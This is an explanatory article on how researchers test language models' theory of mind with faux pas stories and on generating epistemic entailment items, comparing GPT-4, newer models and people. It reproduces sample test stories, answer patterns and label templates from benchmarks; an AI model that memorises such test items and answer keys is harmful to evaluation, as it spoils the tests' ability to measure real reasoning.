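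GPT-4 scored consistently over ten runs of the test, but every run used the same nine stories. On two of them, one about an apartment and one about a competition, it earned exactly 50 of the 60 points available over the ten runs, in both languages. It would get that total by missing the same question every time, so its consistent scores may include repeated mistakes.

The published totals also allow a rough comparison with the story-level scores of 2023. In English, GPT-4 answered nine stories ten times each and lost 44 points over the 90 attempts. If every lost point came from a different attempt, 46 attempts were perfect, or 51 percent. If the lost points were clustered as tightly as the totals for each story permit, 79 were perfect, or 88 percent. Even the lower figure is well above the 27 percent on FauxPas-EAI.

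Several differences could explain the improvement. Holl-Etten and colleagues told the models to choose the single most likely answer, to be brief, and to put themselves in the characters' shoes. They added these instructions after the models gave inaccurate answers and offered several possibilities in pilot runs. The clinical stories may also have been in the models' training data, at least in English.

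The scoring rule also helped GPT-4, because it gave no points for control stories. A model could report a faux pas in every story without losing points. Flan-T5-large's results in 2023 showed how misleading such scoring can be. GPT-4 may well have handled the controls correctly, but its score of 92 percent is not evidence that it did.

Hedging did not reduce the score either. The raters counted words such as "maybe" separately, and the share of answers containing them ranged from 30 percent (GPT-3.5 in English) to 42 percent (GPT-4 in German). People hedged in about 6 percent of their answers to a different story test that the same group had used earlier. GPT-4 scored much lower in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which counted hedged answers as wrong.

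Holl-Etten and colleagues also used the Social Stories Questionnaire, which asks readers to pick out the line in a conversation that could upset someone. It has ten blatant remarks, ten subtle ones and ten passages with nothing upsetting. GPT-4 found 63 percent of the upsetting remarks in English and 67 percent in German. Adults in an earlier study did about the same, with men scoring 60 percent and women 70 percent.

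GPT-4 found nine or ten of the ten blatant remarks but fewer than four of the subtle ones, a difference that this average hides. The questionnaire is not strictly a faux pas test, because the speaker need not be unaware of anything. In one blatant example, a woman tells an old friend that the friend's face has more lines than she remembers. Still, the result is a reason for caution about faux pas tests that use openly unkind remarks, since GPT-4 found such remarks easily.

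#### ToMBench

Chen and colleagues wanted a test that a program could mark and that models had not already seen. They wrote new stories in Chinese, many inspired by social media posts, then used GPT-4 to translate them into English and checked the translations by hand. Their faux pas task has 140 stories, many more than the clinical test, with four questions each.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 77 percent of these questions correctly in Chinese and 72 percent in English. In Chinese, it scored less than four points below the 20 graduate students, who took only the Chinese version. Qwen-14B-Chat, a far smaller model, scored 73 percent in Chinese. The task may have separated strong and weak models poorly because many of its questions have only two possible answers. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason for the high scores.

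The students matched the official answers only about 80 percent of the time, which is surprisingly low, since healthy adults usually do very well on faux pas tests. The question writers checked one another's work and agreed on 98 percent of the answers after discussing their disagreements, but the students were seeing the questions for the first time. Some students were surely careless, but others may have had a different view of what counts as inappropriate.

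Chen and colleagues also calculated story-level scores, which count whole stories rather than single questions. Averaged across the theory of mind tasks, not just faux pas, these were 13.6 points lower than the question-level scores for people and at least 20 points lower for every model. The gap between people and the best model, GPT-4, grew from about 10 points to 16.

#### CogToM and newer models

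Of these studies, CogToM, which Tong and colleagues published in January 2026, tested the newest models on faux pas. It compared 22 models, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4-Fast. Averaged over all 46 tasks, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored more than 80 percent, while the Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45 and 55 percent. Most results were between 80 and 95 percent on the group of tasks that covers faux pas, lies, sarcasm and jokes.

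For each of the 127 faux pas stories, the model answers one question, choosing from four options which sentence is inappropriate. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in different orders, so a model could not benefit from a tendency to choose, say, option B. In the example they print, one option is that there are no inappropriate sentences. This option seems to be only a distractor, since they describe the stories as containing a typical faux pas.

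That example resembles the clinical story about dinner ladies. A new pupil says that his mother works in the school cafeteria, and a classmate who has just walked over says that she dislikes the cafeteria "aunties" because they look scary. The other two sentences to choose from are a plain statement about the mother's job and an invitation to go out after school. A model can find the answer by choosing the only unkind sentence. There is no belief question, so it doesn't have to work out whether the classmate had heard about the mother's job.

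GPT-5.1 also helped make the test, generating most of the stories from examples and suggesting the correct answers. Two trained annotators then answered each question independently. On the faux pas task, they agreed with each other on 93 percent of the questions, and both agreed with GPT-5.1's answer on 91 percent. The researchers revised or removed questions where people disagreed with the suggested answer. This checking makes the answers more trustworthy, but GPT-5.1 was still scored on a test it had largely written, so its result is weaker evidence than that of a model from another company.

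Newer models also do well on a related test, Strange Stories, a set of seven stories about situations such as sarcasm, misunderstanding and double bluff. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn reported near-perfect scores for GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Claude and Grok models. The models had to explain why a character had said something, so they could not succeed just by picking out a rude sentence. The study did not include a faux pas test.

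CogToM's separate "see-know" task is closer to the belief question. It tests whether a model understands that what people know depends on what they have been able to perceive. GPT-5.1 scored 62 percent on it, compared with 96 percent on questions about emotions that people hide. If that weakness carries over to faux pas stories, GPT-5.1 could recognise that the cafeteria remark was hurtful and still be wrong about whether the girl knew whose mother worked there.

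## Telling missing inference from caution and from habit

In 2023, GPT-4 could explain why a remark would hurt someone but often got the belief question wrong. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) ran experiments to find out why in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave five tests of social reasoning to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, which Meta lets anyone download. Their faux pas test had the ten faux pas stories from the child test and five new ones, but no control stories. Each model took it 15 times, and 51 people took it once. Only the belief question counted towards the score, and only a clear "no" was correct.

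GPT-4 scored about 60 percent on the faux pas test, while people scored about 90 percent, according to Holl-Etten and colleagues. It did at least as well as people on the other four tests, which covered false beliefs, hints, irony and strange stories. GPT-3.5 failed almost every faux pas story. LLaMA2-70B did worse than people on hints, irony and strange stories, but it got a perfect score on the faux pas test in all but one of its runs.

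### Three explanations for a low score

In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her best friend Lisa comes round and says the curtains are horrible and that she hopes Jill will get new ones. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, about 92 percent of people gave the expected answer, "no". GPT-4 replied that this was unclear from the story.

In nearly all of their mistakes, the GPT models declined to say whether the speaker knew. Only two responses out of 349 said that the speaker did know, so the models, unlike some of the patients with brain damage, were not mistaking slips for deliberate insults.

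Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. One is named after Buridan's ass, a donkey in a fable that starves because it cannot choose between two equally good bales of hay. Each explanation predicts a different response if the examiner asks which answer is more likely.

| Explanation | What the model does | Predicted response when asked which is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of inference | Does not work out what the speaker knew | Does not offer the speaker's ignorance as a plausible explanation |
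| Buridan's ass | Finds several explanations but cannot rank them | Presents several explanations as equally likely |
| Excess caution ("hyperconservatism") | Ranks ignorance as the likeliest explanation but does not commit to it | Says that the speaker probably didn't know |

The original answers could not show whether GPT-4 had missed the inference or was being cautious. In the study's supplement, the researchers rescored them, giving credit whenever a model mentioned ignorance as a possibility. Scores rose only slightly, so GPT-4 had usually not included the right answer among several possibilities. It mostly said that the story did not contain the information.

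That reply is sometimes reasonable. The first draft of the paper used the clinical story in which an uncle says he dislikes apple pie, not knowing that his niece has baked him one. One reviewer, whose reports appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, agreed with GPT-4 that the uncle might have known. Perhaps he thought the family remembered his dislike, when they had forgotten. The researchers then found from the human answers that only 78 percent of people had given the expected one. They replaced the pie story with the curtains story as their example. It is easier to justify marking a doubtful answer as wrong when nine in ten people agree on the right one.

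### Asking which is more likely

The researchers then repeated the test with a reworded belief question. For the airplane story, instead of asking whether Richard remembered who gave him the toy, they asked which was likelier, that he remembered or that he didn't. A model could now give the expected answer without claiming to be certain.

GPT-4 answered correctly every time over 15 runs of 15 stories. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but it missed the faux pas in about 9 percent of cases and in about 3 percent needed a follow-up question about the most likely reason the speaker had said the wrong thing.

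These results fit excess caution much better than the other two explanations. But the correct answer for every story was that the speaker probably didn't know, so a model that habitually attributes ignorance to people would also have got a perfect score. The same habit could explain LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score on the original test.

A second reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour had raised a version of this problem. Without giving GPT-4 a story, the reviewer asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether anyone in "the story" had said something they should not have said. It nearly always answered "yes". The researchers replied that a habit of saying "yes" could not explain their results, because it would have produced wrong answers to the belief question, where GPT-4 almost never said that the speaker knew. But they accepted that a habit of saying "didn't know" could explain them. The surprising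 score of LLaMA2-70B strengthened this concern. They had added that model after the first reviewer asked for one that others could test again later and the second asked for a wider range of models.

### Changing the remark and keeping the story

To check for such a habit, the researchers wrote six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. Ten years later, now much more confident, he meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion. Only her remark to him changes:

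- **Faux pas:** Amanda describes an awkward boy from her English class who wrote poetry, and hopes he isn't there.
- **Neutral:** Amanda asks where the bar is.
- **Knowledge implied:** Amanda asks Michael whether he still writes poetry.

The question is whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her English class. A reader who uses the story should answer "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, and "knew" more often after the remark about still writing poetry. A reader with a fixed habit will give the same answer for all three versions.

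About 900 people each read one version of one story. Each model answered every version 15 times in separate chats, which gave 90 answers for each type of ending.

| | Unsure after faux pas | Unsure after neutral remark | Unsure when knowledge implied | More "didn't know" after faux pas than neutral? | More "knew" when implied than neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 of 303 | 28 of 303 | 0 of 298 | Yes | Yes |
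| GPT-4 | 6 of 90 | 42 of 90 | 17 of 90 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | Yes | No clear difference |

GPT-4's answers moved in both expected directions, so it did not simply attribute ignorance to everyone. Its answers were most often uncertain after the neutral remark, where the story gives the least evidence.

GPT-4 was also far more cautious than people, even with the reworded question. After neutral remarks, it was unsure in 47 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent for people. When the speaker gave a clue, as Amanda did by asking whether Michael still wrote poetry, GPT-4 was unsure in 19 percent of its answers, and no person was unsure.

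Much of GPT-4's shift between the neutral and knowledge-implied versions is this drop in unsure answers, from 42 to 17. The researchers measured the shift with a chi-square statistic, which is larger when two sets of answers differ more, and got 18.1. The drop in unsure answers would produce about 15.8 by itself. The balance between "knew" and "didn't know" among the other answers may have changed only a little. This is still a sensible response to new evidence, but it is a weaker result than a switch from "didn't know" to "knew".

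LLaMA2-70B said "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, so it did not have a completely fixed habit either. But its answers did not clearly differ between Amanda asking about poetry and Amanda asking for the bar. Strachan and colleagues conclude that its excellent score on the original test may have been an illusion. The missing difference alone is weak support for this, because by their own calculation the data were only about 1.8 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

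LLaMA2-70B's answers to the detection question are more damaging. When asked whether somebody had said something they should not have, it answered yes for every version of every story, including the one in which Amanda asks where the bar is. GPT-3.5 reported an offence after 71 percent of the neutral remarks, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4 and 19 percent for people.

People reported an offence in 30 percent of the knowledge-implied versions, which is surprisingly high for remarks that were meant to be harmless. The stories may partly explain this. In one, Jim invites his colleague Ann to his parents' new restaurant, and she says she doesn't want his parents to assume they are dating. Her remark shows that she knows who owns the restaurant, but it is also awkward to say to a colleague.

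### Whether choosing the likelier answer is the same inference

Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could infer what a speaker knew but was too cautious to say so. They suggest that this caution came from training meant to stop models from making things up. The second reviewer objected that interpreting a hint also requires inference from incomplete information, and GPT-4 was better than people at interpreting hints. The researchers replied that the hinting test invites speculation, whereas the belief question requires the model to commit to a conclusion.

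The researchers' answer is plausible because asking what somebody meant by a hint presupposes that they meant something, while someone asked whether Lisa knew about the curtains can reply that nobody can tell. But the explanation about training remains a guess, since the researchers did not compare versions of GPT-4 with and without that training.

The reworded question also supplies part of the inference, because it names both possibilities and prompts the model to compare them. Most people reading about the curtains made that comparison without being asked and then committed to one possibility. The researchers acknowledge this difference. They think GPT models may be able to make such inferences but do not make them "spontaneously" to reduce uncertainty, as people do.

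The explanations that the models volunteered, which the researchers sorted into types in the supplement, add to the doubt. The models rarely gave a full explanation, meaning one that describes what would have happened otherwise, for example that Alice would have been more careful if she had realized that Emma hadn't heard the competition results. They more often repeated events from the story, and their most common elaboration was circular. For example, one model answered that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new, as she made her comment without realizing that Jill had just bought them.

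Circular explanations are weak evidence against the models, though. The researchers had not asked for explanations, and they gave the reworded test only to models, so it is unclear how often people would also have given circular ones. The remark itself is often the main evidence that the speaker was unaware, as with Nicky and the surprise party. Someone who says "she can't have known, or she wouldn't have said it" is making a good inference, and a slightly careless version of it would be circular.

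The three-version experiment is better evidence that GPT-4 used the stories, but it does not rule out a shortcut based on the tone and subject of the remarks. In all six stories, the faux pas is a criticism of a person, a painting, a car, a restaurant, a present or a song. None of the knowledge-implied remarks is an insult, and most are friendly. A program could therefore answer "didn't know" after a criticism, "knew" after a pleasant remark on the same subject, and "can't tell" after anything else. Its answers would follow a pattern much like GPT-4's without any reasoning about what Amanda had noticed. Nothing in the study shows that GPT-4 used this shortcut.

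The reviewers never agreed on how much the study had established. One wanted the paper to state that GPT-4 had theory of mind at a human level. The second reviewer praised the new experiments but still opposed publication, partly because many of the tests were old enough for models to have memorized them.

### Evidence from later studies

The instruction to give the single most likely answer may have helped GPT-4 reach 92 percent in the study by Holl-Etten and colleagues, which would fit the idea of excess caution. But they list other possible reasons their result was so much better than the 2024 result, including different questions, different scoring and changes to GPT-4 itself, so their study cannot show how much the instruction contributed.

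Newer models have made different mistakes. In the study by de Haan and colleagues, one of the few errors on the Strange Stories involved a double bluff, in which a character tells the truth expecting not to be believed. Three models considered this explanation in their written reasoning but chose another that also made some sense. They had found the right answer and were willing to commit to one, but they ranked the possible answers wrongly, which none of the three explanations for GPT-4's low score quite covers.

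Written reasoning can therefore reveal a cause that isn't apparent from the final answer, but researchers often cannot see all of the reasoning. In *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*, de Haan (2025) found that the summaries supplied with GPT-5's answers often left out most of it, and had to ask the model separately to explain its answers.

Games can also show whether a model considers other minds without being told to. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk. A computer opponent played the employer, choosing whether to inspect and adapting to the employee's choices. In one condition, the model first had to predict what the employer would do, and that prediction determined the model's move.

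With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round, well below people. It averaged 27.8 when it had to predict first, and GPT-5 averaged 26.6 with ordinary instructions. Neither of these two scores differed significantly from people's. This suggests that the gap between what a model can infer when asked and what it does unasked has narrowed, at least in this game. GPT-5 reasons before answering by default, so it may be making the prediction without being told to.

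The benefit of asking for a prediction is harder to interpret for the other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 14.2 points to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek's model also improved, though its predictions were no better than chance. These gains cannot have come from predicting the opponent correctly. Only GPT-4.1 both predicted better than chance and scored higher, so its result is the clearest sign of an ability that the ordinary instructions had not brought out.

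Neither these studies nor CogToM, the collection by Tong and colleagues, repeated the 2024 experiment on the models of 2025 and 2026.

### Applying the method to a new model

To diagnose a new model's score, a researcher needs stories in which the correct answer varies. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), for example, tested logical deduction with questions of which exactly half had a provable statement. As the proofs grew longer, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable", whether or not that was correct. If every statement had been unprovable, this habit would have looked like improving skill at deduction.

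A writer can adapt the café story for a faux pas test so that Leo knows the key fact in only some versions and his tone doesn't reveal which ones. In each version, he looks at the picture Priya's father painted and then speaks to Priya.

| Leo's remark | Tone | Did Leo probably know who painted it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Whoever painted that must have been in a gloomy mood." | Critical | No |
| "Your father must have been in a gloomy mood that day." | Critical | Yes |
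| "Whoever painted that must have been in a wonderful mood." | Friendly | No |
| "Your father must have been in a wonderful mood that day." | Friendly | Yes |
| "Do you have oat milk?" | Neutral | The story does not show |

The original story says that this is Leo's first visit. That sentence must be removed because it would make ignorance the more likely answer even when he asks for oat milk. Other stories should use different clues, or a model could learn to look for the word "whoever".

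The oat milk version has no correct answer. It shows which answer a model tends to give when it has little evidence, and the results are best compared with people's answers to the same story. A model that often answers "can't tell" here may be reasonable. If it gives that answer just as often after the other four remarks, it is either too cautious or not using the clues.

Asking the belief question in both wordings helps separate these possibilities. The plain wording is "Did Leo know that Priya's father painted the picture?" The likelihood wording is "Is it more likely that Leo knew or didn't know?" Each should go in a separate chat so one answer cannot influence the other.

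| Plain wording | Likelihood wording | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "can't tell" | Follows the clues in the story | Excess caution |
| Mostly "no", whatever Leo says | Mostly "didn't know", whatever Leo says | Habit of attributing ignorance |
| Mostly "can't tell" | Does not follow the clues | Missing inference, or inability to choose |
| Follows the clues | Follows the clues | The model uses the story without extra help |

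The questions also need careful wording. One clinical item asks whether Alice realized that Emma hadn't heard the competition results. Alice apparently doesn't realize this when she speaks, but she may a moment later, when Emma asks what she means. People and models sometimes answered "yes" for this reason, and the researchers accepted that answer. Adding "when she spoke" to the question would have removed the ambiguity.

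Some people misunderstood the detection question in a different way. They understood the faux pas but took the question to be about blame, so they answered that nobody had said anything wrong because the speaker didn't know. When Strachan and colleagues required correct answers to all four questions, people's scores fell noticeably while the models' scores hardly changed. People still did better than both GPT models.

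Every new version of a test should therefore be given to people as well as to models. The same researchers altered some false-belief stories, for example by making the containers transparent, so that a returning character could see where the object was. GPT-4 usually still said the character would look in the old place, but so did many people. In another version, the character learned about the move in advance from a phone call, a text message or a conversation. People generally got this version right and GPT-4 did not, so it is much better evidence of a weakness specific to the model.

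Finally, running the same story many times is no substitute for writing more stories. GPT-4's 90 answers for each type of ending came from only six stories, so one badly written remark could affect 15 of those answers.

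## Building entailment items from verbs of knowing and believing

A short program can generate thousands of epistemic entailment items, whereas a person has to think up each faux pas story. Cohen wrote such a program in 2021 for a Stanford University course on natural language processing. It needs a set of ordinary sentences, some names, some epistemic verbs and a few rules for determining the labels.

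### From a photo caption to a labelled item

The sentences come from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, whose premises are captions that people wrote for photographs. One caption is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people." The program turns it into an item in five steps:

1. It picks the caption at random.
2. It puts a name and an epistemic verb in front: "Michael knows that a black race car starts up..."
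3. If the item needs a second state of mind, it adds another name and verb: "Ann thinks that Michael knows that a black race car starts up..."
4. It pairs this premise with a hypothesis, such as "Michael knows that a black race car starts up..."
5. It attaches a label, "entailment" or "non-entailment". Ann could be wrong about Michael, so this item gets "non-entailment".

Cohen labeled each template, such as "*a* thinks that *b* knows X, therefore *b* knows X", rather than each item. Each template yields 300 items. The names come from a list of the most common American names, and Cohen chose six factive and four non-factive verbs.

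The nesting works because adding "Michael knows that" before a complete statement makes another complete statement, which can then follow "Ann thinks that", and so on without limit. The results are not always natural English. Some photo captions are only phrases, such as "two dogs on a beach", which cannot grammatically follow "knows that". The captions are also long, averaging 13 words, so Cohen made a second version from 400 sentences that average six words.

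### Three rules for the labels

Cohen writes K<sub>a</sub>(X) for any sentence in which person *a* stands in a factive relation to X, such as knowing or seeing it, and B<sub>a</sub>(X) for any sentence with a non-factive verb. V<sub>a</sub>(X) can be either. Three rules then produce most of the labels:

- **Factive verbs (F):** K<sub>a</sub>(X) → X. If Ann knows that there is milk, there is milk.
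- **Non-factive verbs (NF):** B<sub>a</sub>(X) ↛ X. Ann may think that there is milk when there is none.
- **Closure (C):** if X → Y and V<sub>a</sub>(X), then V<sub>a</sub>(Y). If Ann believes something, she also believes what follows from it.

"John thinks that Ann knows there is milk", or B<sub>j</sub>(K<sub>a</sub>(m)), entails "John thinks there is milk", or B<sub>j</sub>(m). F gives K<sub>a</sub>(m) → m. John thinks that K<sub>a</sub>(m) is true, so B<sub>j</sub>(m) follows by closure.

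The same premise does not entail "Ann thinks there is milk", or B<sub>a</sub>(m). Knowing something is usually assumed to include believing it (though Cohen's three rules do not contain this assumption), so if Ann knew there was milk, she would also think so. But the premise gives us only John's opinion that she knows, and under NF his opinion does not entail that she does.

A counterexample shows that the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Suppose Ann usually does the shopping, so John assumes that she knows about the milk. In fact, she has been away all week and thinks the carton is empty. The premise is true and the hypothesis is false, so the label is "non-entailment".

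### One person, several people, and people who draw inferences

Cohen sorts the templates into three families. In the last, X and Y are a pair of SNLI sentences in which X entails Y.

| Family | Premise | Hypothesis | Follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Michael knows that X | X | Yes |
| | Michael thinks that X | X | No |
| | Michael thinks he knows that X | Michael knows that X | No |
| | Michael knows he thinks that X | X | No |
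| | Michael knows he thinks that X | Michael thinks that X | Yes |
| Several people | Michael thinks that Ann thinks that X | Michael thinks that X | No |
| | Michael thinks that Ann thinks that X | Ann thinks that X | No |
| | Michael thinks that Ann knows that X | Ann knows that X | No |
| | Michael knows that Ann knows that X | Ann knows that X | Yes |
| | Michael knows that Ann knows that X | Michael knows that X | Yes |
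| Drawing inferences | Michael believes that X | Michael believes that Y | Yes |
| | Michael knows that X | Michael knows that Y | Yes |
| | Michael believes that X | Ann believes that Y | No |
| | Michael knows that X | Ann knows that Y | No |
| | Michael forgets that X | Michael forgets that Y | No |
| | Michael sees that X | Michael knows that Y | Yes |

The simplest one-person items are controls. If a model labels "Michael thinks that X" as entailing X, it has not learned what *think* means, and its answers to the harder items are difficult to interpret. The inference family also has a control, the SNLI pair without the added names and verbs of knowing or believing, which checks whether the model labels X as entailing Y.

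Forgetting has its own template because it is not closed under entailment. Michael may forget that a woman in a red coat bought bread but still remember that a woman bought bread.

The template about seeing also goes beyond the three rules. Closure keeps the same verb on both sides, so it lets us infer from "Michael sees X" that Michael sees Y, but not that he *knows* Y. For the last step, Cohen uses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's idea that knowledge is the most general factive state. On this view, seeing or remembering that something is so is a way of knowing it.

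Cohen later added more tests. In one, the premise is a bare caption and the hypothesis is that Michael knows it. This does not follow, because the caption can be true without Michael knowing it. Another swaps the people, which also gives a non-entailment, because Ann may know that Michael knows something without Michael knowing that she knows it. A third adds a word such as "wrongly" to a non-factive verb. If Michael wrongly thinks that X, then X is false, so the hypothesis X contradicts the premise. The test has only two labels, so this counts as a non-entailment.

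### The BIG-bench version

Many researchers have come across these items in the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark (BIG-bench), a large collaborative collection of tasks for language models, where the task is called *epistemic_reasoning*. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 2,000 items, with 1,600 for training and 400 for validation. Each entry contains the question, the correct answer, the answer options and a score for each option, so a program can mark every answer.

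The balance of the labels sets the most-frequent-answer baseline. Nine of the 16 templates in the table above are non-entailments, so if every template contributed equally, always answering "non-entailment" would score 56 percent. Shapira, Levy and colleagues give a baseline of 63 percent for their entailment items, so the templates did not contribute equally to those items. A selection from the task may have a different baseline, so anyone who runs one should recount its labels.

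### Where the rules fail

Closure is the most doubtful of the three rules. Taken literally, it means that anyone who knows the basic principles of arithmetic also knows every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet. Logicians call this "logical omniscience". Khemlani (2021) notes in *Epistemic verbs produce spatial models* that logicians, including Hintikka in the book that founded epistemic logic, have long recognised it as psychologically implausible.

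Bio and Khemlani, in *Naïve epistemics* (2026), quote a weaker rule from the philosopher Stewart Cohen that avoids the worst of this problem: somebody who knows P, and who knows that P entails Q, also knows Q. The theorems are no longer a problem, since most people do not know that the basic principles entail them. John's inference about the milk still holds, because anyone who understands "know" is aware that people can only know what is true. The objection therefore matters little for the short items that the program produces, though it would matter more if the step from X to Y were difficult.

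Even the weaker rule has odd results. If Olga knows that there is a queen in a deck of cards, and knows a little logic, then she knows that there is a queen or a king in the deck. Bio and Khemlani think sensible people would reject this conclusion, because nothing has been said about kings. This rarely matters for SNLI pairs, since a person wrote each hypothesis to describe a scene and had no reason to add an unrelated alternative.

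Another difficulty is that SNLI's entailments are often only very likely, like the step from hugging to affection. If Michael watches two actors hug on stage, he may well believe that they are showing affection, but he does not *know* it if they can't stand each other. Closure is therefore more reliable for belief than for knowledge when the entailment is only likely, and the template that goes from seeing X to knowing Y is especially prone to error.

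The verbs on each list also differ more than the notation suggests. If Ann has known for years that her brother owns a car, and today she learns that he owns a red car, she does not learn today that he owns a car, even though owning a red car entails owning a car. Closure fails for *learn* for much the same reason as it does for *forget*, yet *learn* is on the factive list and *forget* gets an exception.

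*Suspect* causes a different problem. Suppose John bought the milk himself and suspects that Ann knows about it. F and closure imply that he suspects there is milk, but he is sure there is, so *suspect* is the wrong verb. The label would be right if the hypothesis used *think* instead.

*Remember* is easier to defend, despite false memories, because the items are in the third person. A narrator who doubted Michael's memory would normally write that Michael *thinks* he remembers locking a door. Cohen's one-person items include that wording.

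### What people infer from the same sentences

Psychologists have tested which inferences people actually draw from sentences like Cohen's.

People apply closure to others, at least for easy steps. Bio and Khemlani told 45 people that Sammy had noticed something moving near some trees. They added that Sammy knows that if it's July, then it's a fox, and knows that it's July. The participants assembled a conclusion from a set of phrases. In 77 percent of answers they concluded that Sammy knew it was a fox, in 7 percent that Sammy believed it was, and in 10 percent only that it was a fox. When both premises used *believes* instead of *knows*, 90 percent of answers were that Sammy believed it was a fox.

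The nested sentences produced a very different result. In another of their experiments, two visitors to a wildlife park see an animal, and one has an opinion about what the other knows or believes. A typical premise is "Amari believes that Riley knows that the animal is a buzzard." Participants answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a conclusion followed. In 2021, Khemlani had used similar sentences, with *thinks* in place of *believes*, and asked 52 people whether they agreed with each conclusion.

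| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows under the rules? | "Yes" in Bio and Khemlani | "Yes" in Khemlani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* knows that *b* knows X | *b* knows X | Yes | 92% | 90% |
| *a* knows that *b* knows X | *a* knows X | Yes | 67% | 98% |
| *a* knows that *b* believes X | *b* believes X | Yes | 75% | Not asked |
| *a* knows that *b* believes X | *a* believes X | No | 69% | Not asked |
| *a* believes that *b* knows X | *b* knows X | No | 83% | 60% |
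| *a* believes that *b* knows X | *b* believes X | No | 69% | Not asked |
| *a* believes that *b* knows X | *a* believes X | Yes | 69% | Not asked |
| *a* believes that *b* believes X | *b* believes X | No | 78% | Not asked |
| *a* believes that *b* believes X | *a* believes X | No | 69% | Not asked |

Five of these rows match Cohen's templates that involve several people. If their answers had been marked against the rules, the people in the 2026 experiment would have scored about 46 percent on those five rows, compared with 60 percent for always answering "no".

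The four items about John, Ann and the milk are no better. They have the same form as the four middle rows in which somebody *believes* X. People said "yes" to those rows 69 to 75 percent of the time, whether or not the conclusion follows, so they would have scored about 52 percent, close to chance.

I would not read this as proof that adults cannot tell John's beliefs from Ann's.

The experiment had only 36 participants, after Bio and Khemlani excluded 16 others who failed attention checks. For each of the four kinds of premise, between 67 and 69 percent said that *a* believes X, so many answers may reflect a general readiness to say "yes". The word "believes" can also suggest "doesn't know", which may have discouraged some participants from saying that Riley believes what Riley knows.

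Another likely reason is that people judged whether the conclusion was probable, not whether it had to be true. If Amari believes that Riley knows it's a buzzard, then Riley probably does know, since people are usually right about such things, but "probably" was not an available answer. Khemlani gave 50 other people a seven-point scale from −3 ("definitely false") to +3 ("definitely true"), with "I cannot be certain" in the middle. The average rating was 1.91 when *a* knew that *b* knew X, 0.57 when *a* only thought that *b* knew, and 0.00 when *a* knew that *b* thought so. An average of zero can also result from strong disagreement, but these ratings are closer to the rules than the forced answers were.

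Bio and Khemlani propose a more specific explanation, in which people picture the situation a sentence describes and then tag the picture with the name of whoever knows or believes it. Mistakes happen when people tag the wrong picture or add a new fact to a picture that is already tagged.

Bio and Khemlani tested this with a scavenger hunt. Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear". There is a globe in the library. It follows that the password is "pear", but not that Taylor knows this, because Taylor cannot see the globe. Participants credited the character with knowing or believing the conclusion in 33 percent of such problems, which Bio and Khemlani call an omniscience error. Cohen's extra test checks for the same mistake by pairing a bare caption with "Michael knows that".

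The error rate depended heavily on how Bio and Khemlani asked the question. It was 27 percent when the problem stated outright that the character did not know about the object. In a further version, it was 21 percent when participants were asked what the character could conclude and 13 percent when they were asked what they themselves could conclude. In these experiments, participants built their answers by clicking on phrases, some of which contained "knows that" or "believes that", which may have suggested the erroneous answers. When people typed their own answers to the original problems, the rate was 13 percent. Bio and Khemlani add that such errors may be rare in everyday life, since conversation would be difficult if they were common.

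### Logic or people as the answer key

These results support two different answer keys. Natural language inference usually goes by what readers would typically infer. By that standard, "Amari believes that Riley knows it's a buzzard" entails "Riley knows it's a buzzard", because five people in six said so, but Cohen's rules give the opposite label.

The rules are more likely to be correct than the answers most people gave. It is easy to imagine Amari being wrong about Riley, and a mistake in arithmetic is still a mistake when many people make it. But Cohen defended the rules on the grounds that they capture common sense, and for several templates most people's answers contradicted them. When a model departs from the answer key on those templates, the score alone cannot show whether it is reasoning badly or has picked up the habits of the people whose writing it learned from.

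A few changes would make the items easier to interpret. The instructions could ask whether the hypothesis *must* be true whenever the premise is, so that a hypothesis being probably true is no longer a reason to answer yes. Researchers could drop doubtful verbs such as *learn* and *suspect*. They should also give people the same items with the same instructions. Scores should be reported separately for each template, because an overall score combines templates on which people agree with the rules and templates on which they don't.

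### Items without a story

The item about the black race car gives no information about who Michael is, whether he was at the race or why he would care. The entailment doesn't depend on what the caption is about. Even with a nonsense caption, "Michael knows that the blick is daxed" entails that the blick is daxed. Readers need to understand the captions only in the inference family, and only well enough to see that one follows from the other.

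Building items from verbs of knowing and believing avoids many of the problems with faux pas stories. Nobody has to argue over whether a remark was rude or guess whether Nicky had forgotten the surprise party, and no ending gives the answer away. The test writer can change one verb and leave everything else the same.

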